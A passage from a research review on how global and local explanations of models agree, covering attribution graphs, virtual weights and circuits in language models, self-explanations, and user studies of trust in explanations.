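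The test would need hundreds of models, as CFIRE's did, because the number of models, not applicants, limits how much it can reveal about global errors. A thousand applicants to one bank provide a thousand local explanations but only one global one.

The researchers should score the three uses separately. For cross-checking, they would compare how many errors each pair exposes at the same rate of false alarms. For averaging, they would measure how far the averaged attributions are from the correct ones, and for choosing, how often the chosen explanation is right. They should also report each score separately for unusual applicants, because a mixed pair could do well on average while wrongly confirming those applicants' letters.

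## Global and local explanations of language models

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). SHAP and LIME can attribute its output to the words in a prompt, much as they attribute a credit score to the columns of a table. Many researchers now try to explain the computation inside the model instead.

In that research, a "feature" is a direction in the long list of numbers that the model computes for each token, rather than an input column such as income in a bank's data. The model learns these directions in training, and one might become active whenever the text is about basketball. Nobody labels them in advance, so researchers first have to find and interpret them.

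A global explanation can be a description of what an internal feature responds to across a large body of text, or a circuit, which is a small part of the network said to perform a whole task. A local explanation can be an attribution graph, which traces how internal features combined to produce one output.

### Tracing a single output

Individual neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a surrogate, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's neuron layers. Their largest surrogate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing the neuron layers with the largest surrogate trained for that model left the most likely next token unchanged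 on only half of the test prompts.

To explain one output more closely, researchers add the surrogate's errors back in and freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The surrogate's output then matches the model's exactly, although the surrogate may still reach it by different steps. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{st}$ to the input of feature $t$, where $w_{st}$ is the weight of the connection from $s$ to $t$. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph.

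For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel paths. One estimates the approximate size of the sum, another computes the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9, and their outputs combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

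### Reading connections from the weights

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also wanted a global account of how features interact, and part of every edge comes from a weight that is the same for all prompts:

$$\text{edge from } s \text{ to } t = a_s V_{st} + \text{the part carried by attention}$$

The "virtual weight" $V_{st}$ measures how closely the output of feature $s$ lines up with the input that activates feature $t$. An analyst can calculate it without running the model on any text.

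Millions of features share a much smaller set of internal numbers, so almost every pair has some connection, even if the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call these accidental connections interference. Many of the largest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Even among the very largest positive weights in the 18-layer model, a significant share joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

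One remedy is to average the local contributions over real text, counting only the tokens where the target is active. Another gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = E\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}, \qquad V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{E[a_t a_s]}{E[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Suppose a feature has a virtual weight of 5 to target A and 0.2 to target B. It is never active together with A, but it has an activation of 10 whenever B is active, which is 5% of the time. The virtual weight to A is 25 times as large as the one to B. However, the expected residual attribution is 0 for A and 0.05 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B, and the target-weighted version is 0 for A and 10 × 0.2 = 2 for B.

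Ranking the game feature's connections by the second average made many more of them interpretable. But some connections with tiny virtual weights also ranked near the top because their features were so often active together. Both averages also miss inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the connection scores 0 even though it always has its effect. Neither average includes the part carried by attention.

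The other remedy was to study a narrow kind of input. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", for example, both fed features for an answer ending in 5. This regional explanation worked much better than the global one.

Interference resembles a problem with tabular explainers that run a model on records that could not exist. The virtual weights correctly describe what would happen if two features were active together, but many pairs of features are never active together.

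Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. When the current token is "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so that weight can only make predictions worse. Another feature, active at line breaks, got its largest positive weights from token positions, but these contributions were almost irrelevant because opposite contributions from attention nearly cancelled them.

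They then ranked all 331 million virtual weights by their effect on the model's output over real text. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's loss, which was about 3.3 at the end of training, by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights to read. So filtering out interference helps with individual features, but it hasn't produced a readable global explanation of even a tiny model. Turner and colleagues suspect that this will take better features rather than a better filter.

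### Do descriptions from a corpus fit a single prompt?

Researchers usually describe an internal feature or a neuron by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for a common theme. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this method can mislead, using an early language model from Google. The passages that most activated a neuron in one dataset suggested one concept, while those from another dataset suggested a different one, and each description looked convincing on its own.

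Transcoder features are easier to interpret than neurons, but their descriptions can still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first concluded from text examples that a feature for "6 + 9" represented any sum ending in 5. They discovered the mistake because addition is simple enough to check every case. A description such as "promotes 'during'" can also be broader than the feature. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, although many features promoted the word on some of the prompts.

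Top examples can also leave out the relevant text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and traced what had activated them. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, tokens further back contributed more.

They therefore describe groups of neurons by their attributions on the prompts of interest, which show which input words activated the neurons and which outputs the neurons promoted. A second language model then predicts those attributions from the description alone. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the predictions for input words had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true values, about the same as with labels written by people (0.78). For outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the human labels 0.65. The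 scores for the automatic descriptions may be too high, since the system keeps the best of several candidates, apparently judged on the same prompts it used to write them.

Descriptions from a corpus can still be useful for a single prompt. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model describe each feature from five corpus examples and the tokens it promotes, then sort the features in an attribution graph into groups. Of 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin, 97 had a group for that step. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activation made that answer more likely.

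However, the language model also had the question and the three most likely answers when it sorted the features. It could have inferred that Texas was the missing step and looked for features about Texas. The experiment therefore shows that the descriptions contained the right information, but not that they would have predicted each feature's role without the prompt. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the known steps. A feature about Texas probably does much the same thing wherever it appears, but the topic of a feature's examples is a poor guide to which step of a sum the feature performs.

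### Circuits for a task and circuits for a prompt

To find a circuit for a task, researchers typically score each part of the network on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-ranking parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a task's circuit matches the circuits of individual prompts. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, with 1,000 prompts per task. Each prompt's circuit was the top 10% of parts, and the task circuit was the parts that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

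They did this once with large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) and once with single neurons. The table shows the results for one attribution method, EAP-IG, which estimates how much the output would change if a part's activity were replaced with its activity on a different prompt.

| | Large components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
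| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Much of the 88.6% agreement between the global and local levels comes from blocks that every task uses. Removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. As with tabular rankings, the score needs a baseline, such as how well an unrelated task's circuit matches the same prompts.

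The neurons give the opposite result. Few of them recur from prompt to prompt, but those that do matter far more to their own task than to others. In a preliminary test on one model, internal features behaved much like neurons, although one might have expected them both to recur across prompts and to matter mainly to one task.

The choice of explainer affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For large components, the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap (Jaccard similarity) of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and a second method found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

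Circuits for individual prompts differ from the task circuit partly because a model may solve the same task in several ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first deliberately mixed prompts from two tasks, addition and remembering which object was in which box. They scored circuits by how much of the model's preference for the right answer they preserved, where 1 means all of it. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. A single circuit from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, so one could not tell from its scores that it combined two mechanisms.

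They then compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as questions about the first box and the eighth. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. Only one of the two did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one model, the circuit for the first box scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Their remedy is to group prompts with similar attributions and find a circuit for each group, much as R-LOCO groups records in tabular data. In all seven pairs where neither circuit worked for the other variant, the method put most examples of the two variants in different groups. For the other 129 pairs, it did not consistently reveal more structure than random groups. The researchers also gave the method the number of groups, which an analyst with a new task wouldn't know.

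Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found similar groups by tracing each prompt separately. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The circuits in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, depended heavily on the order of the names, while those in another model, Pythia, depended more on small changes in wording.

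A task circuit can also match nearly all of a model's outputs but fail on the ones that most need explaining. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four circuits for the same sentence task in GPT-2. In their main comparison, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Choosing at random between the two possible names would have reproduced about half of the model's errors. The circuits did worse because they usually gave the correct name where the model did not.

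Average scores hide this because errors are rare. In one test set, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues searched for pairs of attention head and sentence position that the best-known circuit had left out, and restored 63 of them. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The missing pairs therefore contributed much more to the model's errors than to its correct answers.

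The gap was smaller on some other tasks, and one circuit for completing computer code matched errors slightly better than correct answers. Errors also tend to be choices made by narrow margins, which are harder for any circuit to reproduce. On the sentence task, however, the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers chosen by equally narrow margins. An engineer who asks why a model made a particular mistake is in the same position as the bank's unusual applicant and should probably trace that output directly.

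### When a model explains itself

Unlike credit models, language models can also explain their own outputs in words. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to classify film reviews and rate the importance of each word, either before or after classifying them. They compared these ratings with LIME and with occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and records how the output changes. The three kinds of explanation scored about equally well on standard measures of faithfulness, but the self-explanations differed greatly from the other two on Krishna and colleagues' measures of agreement.

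The faithfulness measures may not have been able to tell good explanations from bad ones, because ChatGPT's stated confidence was too coarse to change reliably when a single word was removed. The results therefore don't show that all three were equally good. Huang and colleagues concluded that the usual way of defining and testing attributions may not suit models like ChatGPT.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, makes a more direct comparison using an attribution graph. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph instead showed the parallel paths, which experiments that suppressed features had confirmed. The two explanations disagree because the self-explanation was wrong about the computation.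 A single sum can't show how often self-explanations are wrong in this way.

### Lessons that researchers haven't tested

As with tabular models, global explanations of language models depend on the data used to compute them, high agreement can be uninformative without a baseline, and regional explanations often work better than global ones. Choosing the data is harder for language models. A bank can average explanations over its applicants, but a general-purpose language model has no obvious population of prompts, so two reasonable choices of text could give different global explanations.

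Laberge and colleagues proved that interactions explain the disagreements for three tabular explainers, but it is less clear whether they do for language models. Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they leave out any interaction in which one feature changes where the model attends. Virtual weights leave out attention altogether. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the difference between attribution graphs and virtual weights comes from these omissions and how much comes from interference.

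The value of agreement as evidence is also untested. Virtual weights and attribution graphs usually come from the same transcoder and share its errors, so a match between them is weak evidence about the original model. A corpus description and an attribution graph are more independent. Researchers could use each to predict a feature's role on a prompt, then suppress the feature to check the predictions. If the predictions were correct more often where the two agreed, that would be the first direct evidence that pairing a global and a local explanation works inside a language model.

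## Whether matching explanations change people's trust

A rejected loan applicant usually can't rerun the model to check an explanation, as an analyst can, and has to decide whether to believe the bank using only its report on the model and the letter explaining the decision. If both name postcode, the applicant may find them more convincing together than either would be alone. Some studies have shown people both global and local explanations, but they provide little evidence of how the agreement itself affects trust.

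### What studies mean by trust

An applicant can trust the model, by accepting its decisions, or trust the explanation, by believing its account of a decision. These two kinds of trust can move in opposite directions. For example, an applicant who believes a letter giving postcode as the main reason for a refusal may stop trusting the model, because they think a lender shouldn't judge people by where they live. Trust in an explanation is warranted to the extent that the explanation is faithful, and trust in a model is warranted to the extent that its decisions are good.

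*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how studies test users' trust, points out that explanations can also be used to reveal when a prediction is wrong. Many researchers neglect this use and assume that explanations should raise trust.

Most studies ask people to rate their trust, and the wording of the question determines which kind of trust they measure. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked about trust in "the model's prediction". Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, used statements such as "I can trust this explanation". Scores from the two studies therefore aren't comparable.

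Trust ratings also predict behaviour only weakly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, people who reported more trust used the AI's explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence slightly less often (−0.29). One participant checked the evidence because they didn't trust the system. Some people who report high trust may simply have checked less.

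Other studies measure reliance, which is whether people act on the model's advice. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) prefers this to rating scales, which it describes as unreliable and open to bias. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counted how often people switched from their first choice to the AI's suggestion. Among people with experience of AI who read text explanations, 51.1% switched when the AI was right and they had been wrong, and 36.9% switched when the AI was wrong. The gap of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of warranted trust than either figure alone, because an explanation that made everyone switch every time would score 100% on both.

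Explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so most participants would have done better by always accepting its answers.

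In the remaining tests, people predict what the model will do in a new case or try to find its mistakes. These tests come closest to measuring warranted trust in the model, since someone who can anticipate its errors knows when to ignore it.

### Adding a global explanation to a local one

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to explain why user studies of AI assistance contradict one another. Their conclusions about global explanations rest on four studies. Global explanations helped people understand the model in the studies by Dodge and colleagues and by Wang and Yin. In Wang and Yin's study, they also raised trust and kept people from trusting the model too much. In the studies by Ahn and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues, global explanations increased people's workload without improving their performance.

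Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that the task explains the difference. People who predict an outcome from a table of data need to know how much each variable counts, whereas people who judge a text can read it and make up their own minds. This is plausible, but the survey's table doesn't fit it well. The survey's text describes both unhelpful cases as predictions about the future from material such as text or images, but the table lists Ahn and colleagues' study under numerical and categorical data, and Lai and colleagues' task as a judgement about the present. Elsewhere, the survey cites Wang and Yin as evidence that global explanations had no effect. The task may well matter, but four studies with conflicting descriptions can't show how.

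Earlier experiments compared the two levels more directly, although few measured trust. Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021) summarise two in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*. Dodge and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Local explanations helped people judge the fairness of individual cases, while people found global ones more useful for understanding the model. Huber and colleagues asked people to evaluate reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. People who saw both kinds of explanation did best.

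Radensky and colleagues' system recommends computer-science papers. Its global explanation listed the 80 terms most closely related to a user's feed, and each local explanation gave two to four terms that had led to one recommendation. In an experiment with 30 researchers, 15 used each kind of explanation in turn and 15 had both together. Those who had both together were more confident that they could explain how the system should improve. They were also keener for the local explanations to focus on the highest-rated terms rather than cover a variety.

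This second preference is the closest thing to evidence that people want the two levels to match. Radensky and colleagues suggest that users with a global explanation expect the local ones to be consistent with it. But the system added some random terms to the local explanations to give users more terms to adjust. Users with a global explanation could adjust terms there, so they may just not have needed the random ones.

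Neither result stayed significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. With 15 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or more, so this experiment would probably have missed any realistic effect.

A second experiment tested understanding by asking another 30 researchers to mark which of six recommendations were irrelevant and predict which of three papers the system would rank last. People with both explanations did no better than people with one. They opened only 2.7 local explanations on average, compared with 9.3 among people who had only local explanations, perhaps because of how the interface worked. Every group in both experiments had some explanation, so the experiments can't show whether explanations helped compared with having none.

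People can also feel that they understand a combined explanation when they don't. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed 49 people explanations of decision trees that predict heart disease. The local version gave the rule that put one patient at high risk. Their "global" version listed every high-risk rule in the tree and then stated which one applied to the patient, so it combined both levels. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

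| | Rated understandability | Rated completeness | Errors about which features matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, simple tree | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Both levels, simple tree | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Local, complex tree | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Both levels, complex tree | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

People shown both levels made more than twice as many errors as those shown only a local explanation, but rated the explanations about as highly. Part of the gap in errors comes from the test, because people shown both levels had to identify every feature in the tree rather than only those in one rule. The versions also used different trees.

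In a study by Sivaprasad and colleagues, 11 people strongly preferred the local explanations and 16 strongly preferred the longer ones. The researchers didn't ask about trust, and both levels of explanation always matched because they came from the same tree.

### Two recent studies of trust

Newen and colleagues asked 196 people to imagine that they ran a company and had to choose between two programs that recognise handwritten digits. Everyone first compared two programs by their accuracy figures. A group of 100 then compared another two using a visual display. Its global part mapped how many images a program was uncertain about, and its local part showed individual images and whether the program was certain about them.

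The display clearly influenced people, who rated the program with fewer uncertain images 0.6 points better on a six-point scale, or 0.52 standard deviations. Newen and colleagues count this as successful trust calibration. But they had shown people the same accuracy figures for both programs, so the extra trust in one was warranted only if its greater certainty was justified.

People who saw the display were not significantly more satisfied with their explanation than the 96 who saw only accuracy figures (a difference of 0.17 standard deviations), and they did not trust it significantly more (0.07 standard deviations). On the seven-point trust scale, the results are compatible with a true difference of up to about a third of a point in either direction. People who saw the display were also slightly more mistrustful. The paper calls this result statistically significant, but its p-value of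 0.07 is above the paper's own threshold of 0.05.

No group saw only the map or only the individual images, so the study can't show what the combination added. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 said they had relied on the number of certain or uncertain points and 29 on the individual images. The map and the images also seem to have given the same impression of each program. One program had few uncertain images, and those were badly written digits that anyone might misread, while the other had many, including clearly written ones. A third program with a reassuring map and worrying examples would have shown how people react to a mismatch.

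Truss and colleagues tested whether written commentary makes charts more convincing. They showed 128 people seven charts, each about a different model, once with and once without commentary written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Four charts were local explanations, including one each from LIME and SHAP, and three were global, including partial dependence curves for bike rentals. The commentary raised average trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. The gain was 0.256 points for local charts and 0.255 for global ones.

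The level may still make a difference despite these nearly identical gains, as Truss and colleagues acknowledge. The reported standard errors are consistent with a true gap of about 0.15 points in either direction, more than half of the whole effect. Nobody saw both a local and a global chart of the same model, so the study didn't test whether the two levels work better together.

It is also unclear whether the extra trust was warranted, because the study did not test whether people could spot a wrong prediction. Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to present each chart as support for human decisions and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text beside a picture of a circuit board said that such pictures had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. People may have responded more to such reassurance than to the explanation.

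Nearly all the gain in trust went along with a gain in how well people felt they understood the model. Truss and colleagues say this feeling could reflect real understanding or an illusion of it. An illusion is a serious possibility, because people in the heart-disease study felt they understood explanations that they had partly misread.

### How practitioners handle conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues followed their interviews with an online study of 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each person saw five pairs of local explanations of predictions about defendants. If they thought a pair disagreed, they said which explanation they would rely on.

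Participants favoured KernelSHAP in 66.7% of its disagreements with other explainers, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's value by its gradient, in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition, and nearly a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the model. Intuition is a particularly poor guide when the model behaves oddly. If the bank's model penalises one district, the explanation that correctly names postcode may look wrong.

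Nineteen participants also described their own work, and 14 of them had encountered conflicting explanations in it. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used measures such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% had no principled approach, therefore refers to the 12 people in the first two groups.

A conflict between explanations can also affect trust in the model. One data scientist in the earlier interviews described two explanations of the same loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other. The data scientist said the first explanation made the prediction trustworthy and the second did not.

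All of these conflicts were between local explainers. Choosing only one explanation makes even less sense when one is global and the other local, because a bank that kept only its global report would discard the correct reason for the refusal.

*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) reports that disagreeing explanations confused people in several user studies and lowered their trust. It says this could lead people to reject the whole system or choose badly among the explanations. It also warns that a dishonest developer could exploit the disagreement by showing only the explanation that makes an unfair decision look reasonable. A bank would be doing something similar if it hid a mismatch between explanations to keep its customers' trust.

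### Does the match itself matter?

Measuring how matching explanations affect trust requires at least two groups of people who see equally faithful explanations, with the global and local explanations matching for one group but not for the other. A limited search found no such experiment, so the effect appears to be unmeasured.

The closest study is probably *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), which tested whether explanations, and their consistency over time, affect trust in a program as it learns to classify images. Participants watched learning sessions that differed only in their explanations, then said whether they believed the program had learned the correct rule. The paper concludes that explanations affected trust appropriately. But participants followed one kind of explanation over time and did not have to reconcile two explanations of a finished model.

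Suppose two banks send customers identical reports on their models and identical letters about individual decisions, all giving income as the main factor. The first bank's model does rely on income, but the second's relies on postcode, and both of its explainers missed this. Customers of the two banks read the same words, so any trust they gain from the match must be the same at both. When a report and letter disagree, customers can't tell from the documents whether the applicant is unusual or an explainer is faulty. So if matching affects trust at all, matches will sometimes raise trust in wrong explanations and mismatches will sometimes lower trust in correct ones, unless people have some other way to tell them apart.

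In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts each judged a model from either a single explanation, out of three tested, or its actual workings. People who saw the workings found the model untrustworthy, but two of the explanations led people to trust it. Trust seemed to depend most on whether the explanation included race and gender. Two explanations that both left them out would match, and would presumably reassure people at least as much as one.

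People can also notice when an explanation is bad. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) paired three classifiers with faithful or unfaithful explanations. For the moderately accurate classifier, unfaithful explanations lowered people's trust and faithful ones had no significant effect. For the most accurate classifier, both kinds lowered trust. But the unfaithful explanations for that classifier were random, which makes them easier to notice than a plausible list that omits postcode.

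A match between global and local explanations might also make people less careful. Nobody seems to have tested this, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites related evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less.

Some change in trust would be reasonable. In the earlier probability model, a match should raise a reader's confidence in the letter and a mismatch should lower it, unless few applicants are typical. An experiment could compare people's reactions with that model's figures to find out whether they overreact or underreact to a match.

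It would need at least four situations:

| | The report and the letter match | They don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | A typical applicant | An unusual applicant, such as the one who complained about postcode |
| At least one is wrong | Both explainers miss postcode | One explainer misses postcode |

Participants would also need a way to check which explanations are right, such as changing an applicant's details and seeing the new score. They could then rate their trust in the model and in each explanation separately, and predict the scores of new applicants. Without this check, the experiment could still measure whether a match raises trust, but participants could judge whether that trust was warranted only by how plausible the explanations seemed.

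Other groups should see only the report, only the letter or neither, because extra explanation may raise trust whether or not the explanations match. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a study in which a mix of written, visual and example-based explanations raised trust in diagnosis systems, although the same researchers had earlier found no improvement from adding more explanation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses a suitable design to compare two kinds of local explanation, with separate groups that see one kind, the other, both or neither.

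The experiment would need roughly 200 people per group if each person gave one rating and a match changed trust by about as much as Truss and colleagues' texts did. Half the participants could first read a sentence explaining that a feature can matter little overall and still decide a particular case. This might help, since Xuan and colleagues found that people reason better after learning what an explanation can't support. If the sentence removed most of the distrust caused by a correct mismatch, a bank could print it on the letter.
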